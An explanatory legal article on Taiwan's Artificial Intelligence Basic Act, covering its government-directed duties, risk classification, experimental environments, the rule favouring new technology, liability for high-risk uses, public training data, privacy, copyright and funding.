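# Innovation, data and labor provisions of Taiwan's AI Basic Act

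## What the AI Basic Act is and whom it binds

Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is a statute of 20 articles that directs the government to promote artificial intelligence (AI) and control its risks. The Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, passed it on 23 December 2025. It took effect on 14 January 2026, the day President Lai Ching-te promulgated it. The articles that promote AI cover education, funding, public data and settings where firms can test new products. Other articles cover workers, children, personal data and the dangers of AI in general.

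In Taiwanese law, a basic act sets principles and tasks for the government and leaves the detailed rules to other laws. 章 (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, a legal article on the act and intellectual property, describes the legislature as turning ethical guidelines for AI into basic principles of national policy, which have legal standing and which government agencies have to follow. The agencies then have to start work on the statutes that directly regulate AI development and use. Tseng, in *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, likewise treats the act as a guide for later policies, regulations and legal interpretation.

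### Why the duties fall on the government

Because the act takes that form, nearly every sentence has "the government" or a particular agency as its subject, followed by "shall". Even Article 14, on data minimization (collecting and using no more personal data than a purpose requires), addresses the sector authorities rather than the companies that hold the data. These authorities are the ministries and agencies that regulate fields such as health, finance or labor, and they must make sure that AI development avoids unnecessary use of personal data.

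Li and Hsiung conclude in *AI Watch*, a regulatory tracker from the law firm White & Case, that the act puts no obligations on the private sector. The provision that comes closest to one is a sentence in Article 5 that requires high-risk products to carry warnings. It does not specify who must attach the warning, and it applies only after a sector authority has designated the product as high-risk.

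The act does not require a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants to test its model for bias, keep records or explain a refusal. The principles of fairness and transparency bind the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), the sector authority for finance, and will affect the bank only once the FSC has written them into rules for banks. In the meantime, the bank still has duties toward its applicants under older laws. *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告*, a human rights assessment from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), states that the Personal Data Protection Act and the Employment Service Act continue to apply when AI is used.

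The European Union took the opposite approach with its AI Act, which ties risk tiers to market access and compliance duties. Yu, Hsieh and Liu (2026), in *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act*, defend Taiwan's choice, arguing that rigid, technology-specific mandates quickly go out of date in areas such as generative AI, while a stable set of principles can work through testing, procurement conditions and sector guidance. This is a fair argument for flexibility, but under Taiwan's approach, how much protection people get depends on what the ministries do next.

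### From the first bill to promulgation

The act took almost seven years to become law. 章 traces the first bill to May 2019, when 21 legislators led by Hsu Yu-jen proposed a basic act on AI development. The Taiwan People's Party caucus proposed its own bill in September 2022. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, held back, and Yu and colleagues attribute much of the delay to a deliberate strategy of waiting to see what other jurisdictions would do.

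In the meantime, agencies relied on guidelines. The Executive Yuan issued one in 2023 on its own agencies' use of generative AI, the FSC issued another for the financial industry, and MODA issued eight between 2023 and 2025, mainly on the governance of training data. The act builds on these guidelines without replacing them.

The government's own draft came from the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the agency that promotes scientific research. It was announced on 15 July 2024, according to MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* and an NSTC official's travel report, *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), though Yu and colleagues date the consultation draft to April 2024. In 2025 MODA took over the legislative work and began studying a scheme for classifying AI risks. Public hearings and review meetings on the legislators' competing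 proposals started that April, and the cabinet approved its bill on 28 August 2025.

Which of the two agencies should be in charge remained unsettled until late in the process. The cabinet's bill favored MODA on at least one point. According to TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), a law firm's summary of the bill, ministries that found a gap in existing law were to consult the central digital authority on how to fill it. Under the act as passed, they consult the NSTC, which Article 2 makes the central authority for the whole statute. MODA, which had steered the bill, lost the lead role but kept responsibility for the risk classification.

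The choice of agency affects how the act balances promoting AI with controlling it. Yu and colleagues observe that legislators built an innovation-oriented outlook into the act by choosing an agency whose job is to advance research and technology.

### Who does what

The act spreads its tasks over five kinds of body.

| Body | Tasks | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| NSTC | Central authority for the act; staff work for the strategy committee; advice to ministries on gaps in the law | 2, 6, 18 |
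| MODA | Risk classification framework; evaluation tools and methods; consultation on which uses are high-risk | 5, 16 |
| Sector authorities | All matters within their own fields, including risk rules for those fields | 2, 5, 11, 14, 16 |
| Local governments | Authorities for the act at local level; their heads sit on the strategy committee | 2, 6 |
| National AI Strategy Special Committee | Coordination and supervision of national AI affairs; national AI development guidelines | 6 |

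The strategy committee was a late addition to the text, and Yu and colleagues think neighboring countries' laws probably inspired the addition. The premier convenes the committee, whose members are scholars and experts, representatives of industry and private organizations, ministers without portfolio, and the heads of agencies and local governments. It must meet at least once a year and when an emergency or major incident occurs.

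IFLR's *From principles to practice* dates the AI committee's creation to March 2026. The Executive Yuan announced the committee on 21 May (Chung 2026, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*) and assigned the NSTC to draft the national guidelines for the committee to review.

The first meeting took place on 23 June 2026. CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026) reports that it settled on a vision of "sovereign AI". By this the government means a national AI capability with strategic autonomy, based on local data and liberal democratic values. Education, medicine, finance and justice are to be the demonstration fields.

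Premier Cho Jung-tai asked the members at that meeting to help draw up the guidelines, according to SETN's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」* (2026). No report of their adoption had surfaced by early December 2026, so they were probably still in preparation. Article 6 requires the committee to formulate and review guidelines but sets no deadline for the first version, and the annual meeting rule does not supply one.

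### The principles and the articles that control risk

Article 4 gives the government seven principles for promoting AI: human autonomy; fairness, which includes avoiding discrimination; accountability; transparent and explainable systems; security and safety; privacy, together with sound management of data; and sustainable development that supports people's well-being. They apply to both promotion and regulation, so a ministry that subsidizes an AI project is subject to the same principles as one that restricts it.

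The first paragraph of Article 5 lists the harms to prevent. These include injury to people's life, body, liberty or property, and damage to social order, national security or the environment. The paragraph also lists bias, discrimination, false advertising and misleading or fabricated information, when they break existing rules.

The official Chinese text commits the government to less than the English translation suggests. In the translation that Yu and colleagues reprint from the government's law database, the government must "ensure" that AI does not cause these things. The official text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), uses the verb "avoid" (避免) instead. Similarly, in the principle of human autonomy, the translation has the government "ensure" human oversight, while the original has it "allow" (允許) such oversight.

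Article 16 sets out how those general aims should become rules. MODA first draws up a risk classification framework, with reference to international standards. Sector authorities then follow it when they write risk-based rules for their own fields, and they help industries write their own codes of conduct. For the harms in Article 5, the authorities must restrict or prohibit the AI use concerned "in accordance with the law". The act does not list any banned uses, so an agency that wants to ban one seems to need a basis in another statute.

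MODA released version 1.0 of its *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) on 7 July 2026. The framework names the sector authorities as the parties it governs and is reference material for industry and the public. It first explains how Taiwan's risk governance fits together and describes its own scope and core principles, then sets out a procedure for identifying, assessing and responding to the risks of an AI use. A table of risk types supports the identification step, and an appendix has a checklist of risk management measures for officials to use with the procedure.

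For the FSC and the loan-scoring bank, this would mean finding the relevant risk types in the table (discrimination is an obvious candidate), judging how serious they are in lending, and choosing a response. The use and its setting matter more than the model. Yu and colleagues give a similar example, credit assessment, and contrast it with a model that only summarizes documents inside a company.

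One of the responses in version 1.0 is headed "promoting development". MODA refers firms to it for the government's supportive stance toward innovative uses and its expectations for self-regulation. The act's main risk instrument therefore also serves its promotional aim. This need not weaken the instrument, since a ministry that finds little risk has good reason to help rather than restrict. But much then depends on how candidly each ministry assesses the risk.

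Sector rules have been slower to appear than the framework. IFLR describes ministries producing guidance for their own fields at a quickening pace by the summer of 2026, while MODA was still working with them to identify high-risk applications. The measures that Yu and colleagues list for the first months of the act are all guidelines:

- MODA drafted guidelines in March 2026 on labeling AI-generated content and on web crawlers.
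- The education ministry planned one on AI in schools.
- The labor ministry undertook to write one on employers' use of AI.

All of these projects began before version 1.0 came out, and there is still little evidence of sector rules built on the framework itself. It is also unclear how binding such rules have to be. The Chinese term in Article 16, 管理規範, is broad enough that a ministry could plausibly argue a guideline satisfies it.

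Article 19 covers the government's own use of AI. Any agency that uses AI to do its work or provide services must assess the risks and plan how to deal with them, and it must have usage rules or internal controls suited to the task. This is the most direct duty in the act, because the agencies that must carry it out are the ones whose conduct it governs, and it needs no further legislation. Chung reported that Cho set deadlines in May 2026, requiring agencies at all levels to finish their risk assessments by July and to have internal control rules within a year.

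### The January 2028 deadline

Article 18 requires every part of the government to review the laws, regulations and administrative measures in its charge. Where these do not fit the act, or where no applicable rule exists, it must enact, amend or repeal what is necessary within two years of the act's taking effect, by January 2028. *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026) quotes Su Chen-kang, a deputy head of the NSTC, as saying in September 2026 that the government would use these two years to set up risk management and data governance for AI models and their use across industries.

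Until the new rules are in place, if existing regulations don't cover a matter, the central sector authority consults the NSTC and then interprets and applies the law in line with the act. For example, if banking rules don't address whether a customer may ask for a human to review an automated refusal, the FSC could consult the NSTC and interpret its existing rules to include the principle of human autonomy.

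This power applies only where existing regulations do not address the point. If a banking regulation does address it but conflicts with the act, Article 18 requires an amendment and provides no faster alternative. The other tool for resolving conflicts between regulations is the priority rule in Article 11, which favors new technology as long as the seven principles are respected.

The deadline's force depends partly on whether a provision says "shall" (應), which the act uses for tasks, or "may" (得), which it uses for options. The FSC has one of each in the loan-scoring case. Article 16 requires it to write risk-based rules for AI in finance, to the extent that risk management needs them. If the FSC sees that AI lending needs rules and still has none by January 2028, it has failed in a statutory duty. Article 11 allows it to set up an experimental environment where banks could try out a loan-scoring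 system. If it never opens one, it has not breached the act, and a bank that wanted to take part has no complaint under the act.

Even so, the FSC itself decides whether rules are needed. The act sets no penalty for a ministry that misses the deadline and gives citizens and firms no procedure to force the ministry to act, so supervision falls mostly to the premier's strategy committee and the legislature.

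## Experimental environments and the rule that favors new technology

Article 11 deals with AI products that existing rules do not fit. Its first paragraph contains the priority rule for conflicts between regulations, and its second lets sector authorities create experimental environments. Article 17 calls for a liability scheme for high-risk applications and exempts early research from it.

### What an experimental environment can do

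Under the official text from Taiwan's Presidential Office, each sector authority "may" (得) establish or complete an "innovative experimental environment" (創新實驗環境) for AI products and services. The provision has no application procedure, no time limit for trials and no rules to protect participants, and it exempts nobody from any other law.

Some lawyers have read more into Article 11 than it says. Law.asia's *AI Basic Act* compares the environments to regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes specified rules for a limited time. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, lists "regulatory flexibility/exemption for AI pilots" among the act's key points. "Flexibility" is a fair description, but an exemption would need a legal basis that Article 11 does not provide.

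Taiwan faced this problem in 2017, when the cabinet proposed a sandbox for financial technology (fintech). Liu Ying-chen (2017) explained in *淺析金融科技監理沙盒制度下之消費者保護機制* that the sandbox took the form of a special statute because financial supervision in Taiwan is subject to the principle of legal reservation, which leaves certain matters to legislation. If the same reasoning holds for AI, a ministry acting under Article 11 alone can use only the discretion it already has. It could offer a supervised test site, speed up a review or waive one of its own guidelines, but it could not excuse a firm from a license that a statute requires.

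### The two sandbox statutes of 2018

The fintech statute took effect on 30 April 2018, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Act on Financial Technology Innovations and Experiments*. An applicant sends the FSC a plan that covers its business model, the risks and the likely effects on consumers. If the FSC approves, the applicant can run a service that would normally need a license. When the trial ends, the applicant submits a written report, and the FSC then considers changing its rules or giving other help (Conventus Law, 2018). The Financial Consumer Protection Act still protects customers who lose money in a trial.

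A trial lasts up to one year, and the FSC can extend it once by up to six months. According to Global Law Experts, the FSC can grant further extensions if a law needs amending, up to three years in total. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that Jason Hsu called this the longest trial period in the world. Hsu later led the first bill for an AI basic act, under the name Hsu Yu-jen.

Few firms have used it. By 2025 the FSC had approved nine applications, none of them in the previous two years, and four of the nine had succeeded. Legal 500, a guide written by practicing lawyers, attributes this to regulators who assess newcomers as if they were traditional banks, and to cost, since a firm needs enough money to survive the trial and then wait for the rules to change. Many startups work with an established bank instead.

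While the bill was still before the legislature, Peng and Tsang warned in *我國金融科技創新實驗落地機制之檢視與構建* that it lacked a complete route from the sandbox to the market. They proposed separate provisions for financial and non-financial firms, with licenses suited to what each newcomer does. The problem remains, as firms may still need licenses after a successful trial under either sandbox statute, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li. Chambers' *Fintech 2025* (2025) reports that the FSC has invited comments on changing the fintech act.

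The other statute, for unmanned vehicles, dates from late 2018 and took effect on 1 June 2019, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Unmanned Vehicles Technology Innovative Experimentation Act*. It covers cars, aircraft and ships, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs administers it. Hsiung's *Taiwan navigates path on autonomous vehicle law* explains that the statute allows tests on public roads within controlled areas. During an approved trial, the applicant is exempt from certain provisions of named laws. Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (2025) lists laws on road traffic, highways, civil aviation, ships and telecommunications among them.

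These trials can run for up to four years, according to *New drone regulations to come into force in 2020* (2019). Andrew Yeh, the official who drafted the statute, described the timetable to Li and Hwang of DIGITIMES Asia as "2+1+1": two years of road experiments, one year for exemptions from the rules and one year to amend the law where necessary. The last year is meant to address the wait that has deterred fintech firms.

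Take-up is harder to judge than in finance. MODA designates the sites where trials may use particular radio frequencies, and has raised the number of sites from 115 to 158. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Unmanned vehicle technology innovation sandbox* (2026), a program page last updated in October 2026, still encourages firms to take part but does not give the number of approved trials.

Under the sandbox statutes, a company with an AI investment adviser can already apply to the FSC, and one with a self-driving bus can apply to the economics ministry. Article 11 therefore matters most in fields without a sandbox statute, such as medicine and education.

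When the act passed, MODA promised "friendly sandbox environments" but named no field, site or date. No AI experimental environment under Article 11 was publicly known by early December 2026, though a ministry could have opened a small one without attracting much notice.

### How the priority rule works

The priority rule is a single sentence in the first paragraph of Article 11. An official would apply it in three steps:

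1. Establish that there is a conflict. The interpretation or application of the "relevant regulations", apparently those on AI research and use, must clash with "other regulations". The Chinese word for regulations, 法規, covers statutes as well as the rules that ministries make under them.
2. Test the proposed outcome against the seven principles in Article 4, among them privacy, safety, human autonomy and fairness.
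3. If the outcome satisfies the principles, give priority to promoting the supply of new technologies and services.

The sentence does not specify who decides whether an outcome satisfies the principles. In practice, the ministry handling the application would usually decide first, and a court might review that decision later.

The NSTC's 2024 draft contained a milder version of the rule: other laws should not be interpreted in ways that hinder new technology. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights, in *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, objected that this could place the act above the Personal Data Protection Act, financial supervision and medical device law. The cabinet's August 2025 bill had no such rule. 章 traces the enacted sentence to a competing bill from 37 legislators led by Ko Ju-chun, who argued that AI research inevitably conflicts with traditional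 laws.

The same paragraph directs the government to provide measures for "reasonable use" (合理使用) when developers build, train and test AI. The Chinese term is also Taiwan's term for fair use in copyright law. 章 objects that a ministry cannot provide fair use, because only the legislature can create an exception and only a court can find that a particular use was fair. Ministries can offer subsidies and other support, but a general right to train on copyrighted works would require an amendment to the Copyright Act.

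### Can the rule override a statute?

Commentators disagree about how strong the priority rule is. MediaLaws' *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* describes it as a "statutory hierarchy" in which innovation takes priority over existing laws once the principles are met. If that is right, a ministry could set aside an inconvenient provision of a health or privacy statute without asking the legislature to amend it.

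章 rejects this. Under Taiwan's Central Regulation Standard Act, a special rule prevails over a general one on the same matter, even after the general rule is amended. That law does not rank basic acts above other statutes. 章 argues that the AI Basic Act is general, while copyright law and similar statutes are special, so the priority rule cannot displace them.

章 gives the example of student theses. The law requires the National Central Library to keep theses and make them available on its premises, even if a student objects to publication. 章 thinks the library could not rely on the rule favoring new technology to train a language model on a thesis over the student's objection, because such use would fail the test against the Article 4 principles. The example suggests that these principles would limit the rule even if a court accepted the stronger reading.

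Other lawyers describe the act in terms closer to 章's. Tseng and Cheng, in *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, expect ministries to issue interpretive guidance under it. High Court judge Liao Chien-yu (2026), in *醫療領域人工智慧之規範模式選擇*, an article on medical AI, counts the priority rule among the act's strengths but treats it as a principle of interpretation.

The interpretive reading fits the text better. The sentence concerns how officials interpret and apply regulations, and it does not mention suspending them. Article 18 already calls for laws that do not fit the act to be amended by January 2028. Ko's original bill also said that other laws should be amended where necessary, which would have had little purpose if the priority rule displaced those laws by itself. The counterargument is that Article 11 is itself a special rule about AI. Only a court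 can settle the point.

On the narrower reading, the rule can still be the deciding factor when a provision has two plausible meanings, or when two rules conflict and neither is more specific. Ministries make many such decisions, and most never reach a court.

### Liability and the research exemption

Article 17 requires the government to clarify who is responsible for high-risk applications and under what conditions they are liable, and to set up a mechanism for remedies, compensation or insurance. These duties cover only high-risk applications, so their reach depends on which uses the sector authorities designate as high-risk.

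The article leaves the choice of mechanism open. Liao thinks it could provide a basis for compulsory insurance or for no-fault compensation, similar to Taiwan's relief scheme for people harmed by medicines. Patients may need such a scheme because it is hard to prove that an AI system's error caused their injury. Liao proposes a fund, with contributions from the government, medical institutions and industry, that would pay when nobody was at fault or when responsibility was too hard to assign.

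The second paragraph of Article 17 exempts AI research and development "before actual application". The exemption ends when developers test a system in a real environment or use their results to provide a product or service.

These limits address an objection to the 2024 draft. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal reform group, warned that a company could avoid responsibility by claiming that its system was still under testing or in trial operation. Under the enacted text, trial operation in a real environment no longer qualifies for the exemption. The foundation also asked for definitions of research, development and application, but the act has none. For instance, if a hospital ran a system on incoming scans without showing doctors the results, the setting would be real but the system would affect no one's treatment, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption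 applied.

The exemption is also narrow. It releases researchers only from the special liability scheme that the government must create, so they remain subject to ordinary law on negligence, privacy and medical research.

### A hospital tries a diagnostic AI

Suppose a hospital wants to try software that reads chest scans and suggests a diagnosis. It starts by testing the software on archived scans after staff have removed the patients' names. This is research before actual application, so the Article 17 exemption covers it. Privacy law still matters, because removing names does not always make a medical record anonymous.

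The hospital then uses the software on patients in its clinic, where doctors see the suggestions before deciding on treatment. This is a test in a real environment, so the exemption no longer applies, even though the hospital calls the project research and the developer has not yet sold the product.

The existing health laws apply in full. Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration registers medical devices and approves clinical trials, and the Medical Care Act requires written consent from participants in human trials. *從人工智慧基本法邁向值得信任的數位健康生態系* (Liu Han-hsi, 2026), an article by a health lawyer, adds the Personal Data Protection Act and the laws on biobanks and national health insurance data. The health insurance data law covers only data that the insurer collected to run the insurance program. It would apply if the developer wanted to use the insurer's database, but it would not cover the hospital's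 own patient records.

AI software often changes during a trial, and the priority rule could help with this narrower problem. Liao recommends that major updates go through a new review while smaller ones need only a filing with the regulator. For example, one health ministry rule might require a new application after any change to a trial device, while another allows a filing for minor software updates. If neither rule were clearly more specific, the ministry could use Article 11 to choose the filing, provided that the update was safe and doctors could still overrule the software. It could not use Article 11 to waive consent, because a statute requires it and a trial without it would also conflict with the principles of human autonomy and privacy.

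If the software misses a tumor and a patient's treatment starts too late, the patient falls within the group that Article 17 is meant to protect, provided the health ministry has designated this use as high-risk. But the article requires the government to set up a scheme and does not itself give the patient a claim. Until the scheme exists, the patient has to rely on older law. According to the Lee and Li guide, a patient suing under the Civil Code must generally prove fault and a causal link to the injury. Under the Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer is liable unless it can show that its product met the safety standards one could reasonably expect when it went on the market.

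An experimental environment could make such trials easier to organize, but Liu thinks medicine needs a special statute. The statute would create an office in the health ministry to run a sandbox for medical AI. The office would test forms of governance as well as technology, including apps that let patients see who has asked for their data and withdraw consent at any time. Liu's proposal supports the view that Article 11 is not enough when a trial requires exceptions from statutory rules.

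### Does the design favor industry?

Supporters can point out that each of these provisions has a limit. The priority rule applies only to outcomes that respect the seven principles, and the research exemption ends before a system reaches patients or customers. The authorities that know and already supervise each field are in charge of its experimental environments. Liao adds that small companies get more time to adjust than they would under the EU's approach.

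Critics doubt that this helps companies much, because a startup cannot plan a trial around a provision that does not specify how to apply, how long the trial may last or which rules will be relaxed. The Judicial Reform Foundation similarly argued of the 2024 draft that businesses hold back when they do not know what the rules will be. One counterargument is that the fintech sandbox did not become popular despite its detailed procedure, and that ministries can now design trials to suit their own fields. A firm that needs only a favorable reading of an unclear rule may not need a trial. This counterargument works when the obstacle is a ministry's own practice, but not when it is a statute.

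The more serious complaint is that the act favors industry over the public. In *Is Anyone There?*, the Judicial Reform Foundation argued that the draft before the legislature put technological development above everything else. MediaLaws makes a similar criticism of the enacted text, arguing that the government can use its tools for promoting AI now, while protection depends on institutions it has yet to build.

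Part of this criticism is out of date, because MODA has published its risk classification framework since MediaLaws described it as missing. Older laws also protect people in the meantime. Experimental environments are hardly further along than the liability scheme. But the priority rule took effect immediately, and it does favor the new product when an outcome passes the Article 4 test. The act has no matching rule requiring officials to choose the safer reading when the evidence is uncertain. Officials consider safety only through the principles, which are broad enough for a ministry keen to promote AI to find that most products satisfy them.

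## Public data, computing power and state funding

Even under favorable rules, developers need data to train AI systems and computers to run them. Article 13 covers the supply of data, Article 14 the protection of personal data, and Articles 8 to 10 funding and infrastructure.

### Opening, sharing and reusing data

Article 13 requires the government to set up mechanisms for opening, sharing and reusing data, so that AI developers can make better use of it. The article doesn't define these three terms, but MODA's draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization (the draft data act) defines two of them. Under the consultation version, *促進資料創新利用發展條例草案* (2025), data is open if it comes in a common machine-readable format and anyone may use it for any purpose, anywhere and for any length of time. Data is shared if the holder attaches conditions, such as a fee, a limit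 on use or a right to withdraw it. The draft doesn't define reuse, which normally means using data for a purpose other than the original one.

For example, a weather agency collects rainfall records to make forecasts. It opens the records if it publishes them online under an unrestricted license, and shares them if it gives them to one insurer under a contract. Either way, the insurer reuses the records when it trains a model on them to predict flood claims.

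The second paragraph of Article 13 requires the government to strive (致力) to improve the quality and quantity of the data that AI uses in Taiwan. The results of training should reflect the country's multicultural values and protect intellectual property. Because the verb is "strive", this is a duty of effort, and a ministry that tries and fails has not breached it. 章 points out that the term "intellectual property" appears nowhere else in the act. Some legislators wanted to make it one of the principles in Article 4, but the final version of that article does not include it.

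### What the Control Yuan found

The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other agencies, examined the shortage of training data in its *調查報告* (2025). Its main case was TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine), a language model for Traditional Chinese that the NSTC launched in April 2023. Foreign models are trained mostly on English and Simplified Chinese. The NSTC estimated that Traditional Chinese made up less than 0.1% of the training data for OpenAI's models.

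The TAIDE team obtained 58 training datasets from the public sector, 13 of them from government periodicals. Only two, a finance ministry glossary and a list of tourist sights in Tainan, were complete on the government's open data platform. For the others, the platform had either nothing or only links, titles or partial content, so the team had to approach agencies one by one.

The platform listed more than 50,000 datasets, but most were statistics and lists, which are of little use for teaching a model to write. After a meeting in August 2023, MODA gave the team about 1,692 datasets. The team used none of them, and MODA was unaware that they had gone unused.

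Government websites contained more prose, but the rights to it were unclear. Of 186 agency sites, only four had a CC0 declaration, which lets anyone copy the text freely, and three belonged to MODA and its agencies. The team also found that some agencies had bought only the right to display a contractor's text. The public Central News Agency asked for payment, while ETtoday, a private news outlet, offered its material for free.

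MODA told the investigators that the platform exists to list data agencies have already opened and does not collect data for particular users. It also said that text takes more work to screen than tables. This defense is partly reasonable, since a catalog cannot supply text that nobody has cleared for reuse. But MODA's founding statute puts it in charge of data governance, and the Control Yuan faulted both the ministry and the cabinet for failing to organize the work.

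MODA promised to remind agencies to label their websites more clearly and said it would develop standards for "AI-ready" data. It also pointed to the draft data act, but Lin Yi-jing, then deputy minister and now minister, conceded that the draft contained no penalties. The investigators concluded that the draft gave the government no effective tool to make agencies release data.

### The training corpus and its license

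MODA built a central store of text, the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, which went online on 24 December 2025, the day after the act passed. By April 2026 it held more than 3,000 datasets and 1.1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to MODA's *業務概況報告* (2026), a report to the legislature. More than 200 agencies are involved. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so the corpus is better suited to adapting a model to Taiwanese usage than to building one from scratch.

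The ministry also wrote standard license terms for training text, now in version 1, which should spare developers the separate negotiations that slowed TAIDE. The corpus includes policy plans and reports that copyright does not protect, and research reports and publications whose copyright the government owns. Developers in Taiwan and abroad have to apply for access, which looks closer to "sharing" than to "opening" in the draft data act's terms. The standard license also cannot cover text that an agency does not own.

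The clearest step so far toward the multicultural aim is the addition in July 2026 of about 20 million tokens of Hakka-language and related cultural material, less than 2% of the April total. *數發部 新聞* (2026), a financial news page from 鉅亨網, lists the addition among MODA's announcements.

In September 2026 MODA began asking authors and publishers for text too, and Lin donated two of his own books. Participation is voluntary and unpaid, and contributors can ask MODA to remove their work (林承志, 2026, *數發部研議AI資料使用報酬，費率與分配方式待訂*). However, removing a book from the corpus does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

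章 argued in February that rights holders would supply large amounts of good text only if they received a fair share of the benefits. At a July hearing, representatives of magazine publishers and software companies made a similar point and asked for a system to match rights holders with paying developers. In October MODA proposed that AI companies pay for the data they use. According to 林, MODA has not yet set rates, a way of dividing the money or a start date.

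### How the draft data act would work

The draft would turn the general duty in Article 13 into procedures for five kinds of data transfer:

| Transfer | Main rules in the consultation draft |
|---|---|
| Agencies open data to everyone | Compulsory for information already public under freedom of information law, with exceptions; free of charge |
| Agencies share data with outside users | Optional; normally through non-exclusive licenses; agencies may charge, with discounts for startups or research |
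| Agencies share data with each other | On request; a common superior settles disputes |
| Companies share data with each other or the government | Voluntary; between companies, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
| Holders donate data for public purposes ("data altruism") | Voluntary and unpaid, through a government agency or nonprofit body |

The draft keeps the Personal Data Protection Act in force for all of these transfers, and copyright and trade secret law also continue to apply, as its notes confirm. Bodies that handle donated data must be able to process it, keep it secure and protect personal information. According to MODA's English summary, *Draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization*, agencies would also appoint chief data officers, and an advisory council under the cabinet would coordinate their work.

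Officials who break the law while opening government data would also be protected from personal liability, unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The agency would remain liable. This addresses a plausible reason for the shortage, since officials gain little by releasing a dataset and may be blamed if something goes wrong.

Even where the consultation draft requires agencies to open data, an agency may decline if doing so would hinder its work, infringe someone's rights or meet another legitimate obstacle. The drafters' notes give high cost as an example. The notes also state that the draft gives citizens no right to request open data. Liu Ching-yi, a legal scholar who advised the Control Yuan's investigators, had already complained that Taiwan lacked such a right while other countries had written one into law.

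章 is concerned that the draft's definition of government data, which includes data that agencies have "obtained", could cover other people's copyrighted works. A ministry that applied the priority rule to this definition might open works that it does not own. The exception for other people's rights should prevent this, but excluding such works from the definition would be safer.

MODA consulted the public on the draft from June to August 2025. Its accounts differ on when it sent the draft to the cabinet. Its April report to the legislature gives 31 October 2025, while its page on the bill, *Data Innovation & Utilization Act (Draft)*, gives March 2026. MODA may have submitted the draft twice, and the version before the cabinet may differ from the one it consulted on. The ministry's legal staff were still working on the draft in July 2026, according to the minutes, *第26次主管會議紀錄* (2026). No cabinet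 approval had been reported by early December.

### Privacy and copyright

Article 13's call for more data can conflict with Article 14's call for data minimization. To support minimization, sector authorities must consult the personal data protection authority, as Digital Policy Alert notes. They must also promote privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the start. The two articles rarely conflict over policy plans and most research reports, but they do conflict over records about individuals, such as patient files, which can be among the most useful data for AI in medicine and welfare.

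Technology can reduce this conflict. MODA is testing privacy-enhancing methods with the interior ministry's statistics department and financial institutions. One such method is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones.

It is less clear how much Article 14 can achieve while the privacy regulator is still being established. AmCham Taiwan's *2026 digital economy position paper* (June 2026) still referred to the regulator's "Preparatory Office". The business group complained that the office let individual agencies decide how to use their powers when demanding user data from companies. Those demands were unrelated to AI training, but an office that takes this approach may also hesitate to challenge a ministry under Article 14.

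Copyright also limits which data developers can use. In a 2023 letter, Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office stated that training a model on protected works involves copying them, so the developer needs permission unless fair use applies. The Control Yuan thought a single letter was too little guidance for a fast-moving industry. Some lawyers the office consulted wanted a more generous reading of fair use, at least for training, while others preferred a new exception modeled on Japanese law. 章 proposed a statutory license, which would let developers use works without asking but require them to pay.

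The office has so far chosen guidance over legislation. It published a draft guideline on generative AI and copyright in 2026, but its deputy head told the July hearing that the guideline would not bind the courts.

Developers have reason to be cautious in the meantime. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court imposed criminal liability and substantial damages for using web crawling, the automated copying of web pages, to develop database services. Law.asia calls the ruling a landmark that raises doubts about collecting training data from the internet. The case did not concern training an AI model, so it does not settle whether training can be fair use, but it shows that copying material from publicly accessible websites can lead to a conviction.

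### A developer asks for a ministry's archive

Suppose a company building an AI assistant for farmers asks the agriculture ministry for its archive. The archive contains the ministry's own plans, studies by outside consultants, and letters in which farmers give their names and addresses and describe their debts.

Article 13 only requires the government to create mechanisms, so it does not entitle the company to any of this. If the ministry wants to help, it has to sort the archive first. It can easily share its own plans by putting them in the training corpus, where the company can apply for them.

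The ministry can license a consultant's study if its contract gave it the copyright. If the contract gave it only the right to publish the study, the consultant has to give permission. The company would still need that permission if it copied the study from the ministry's website, since publication does not amount to a license.

The letters are harder still to use because farmers wrote them to get help, so the ministry would need a legal basis under the Personal Data Protection Act to train AI on them. Training doesn't require names and addresses, so the ministry should remove them to comply with the aim of Article 14. Even then, a letter from the only orchid grower in a village may identify its writer, and the writer may hold copyright in the text. A better solution might be for staff to write a new set of common questions and answers based on the letters. The new set would be nearly as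 useful for training, and the ministry would own it.

The priority rule would not change much here, because on its more plausible reading it cannot displace privacy or copyright law. The draft data act would help somewhat more. The ministry would have to open any plans it had already published, unless an exception applied. It could also share, under conditions such as a ban on passing it on, other material it has the right to release. An official who overlooked a name in a file opened to the public would usually avoid personal liability, although the ministry would not.

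### Funding and tax relief

Articles 8 to 10 require the government to budget generously for AI "within its fiscal capacity" and keep funding steady enough to carry out its policies. It must also promote research, applications and infrastructure, and support the industry through subsidies, investment, tax relief or similar measures. 章 suggests using such subsidies to help developers pay for copyright licenses.

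The articles do not set a funding amount or a share of the budget. Because of the words "within its fiscal capacity", a government that cuts AI spending in a bad year could argue that it has complied. The funding duty mainly helps ministries that want to defend an AI program in budget negotiations.

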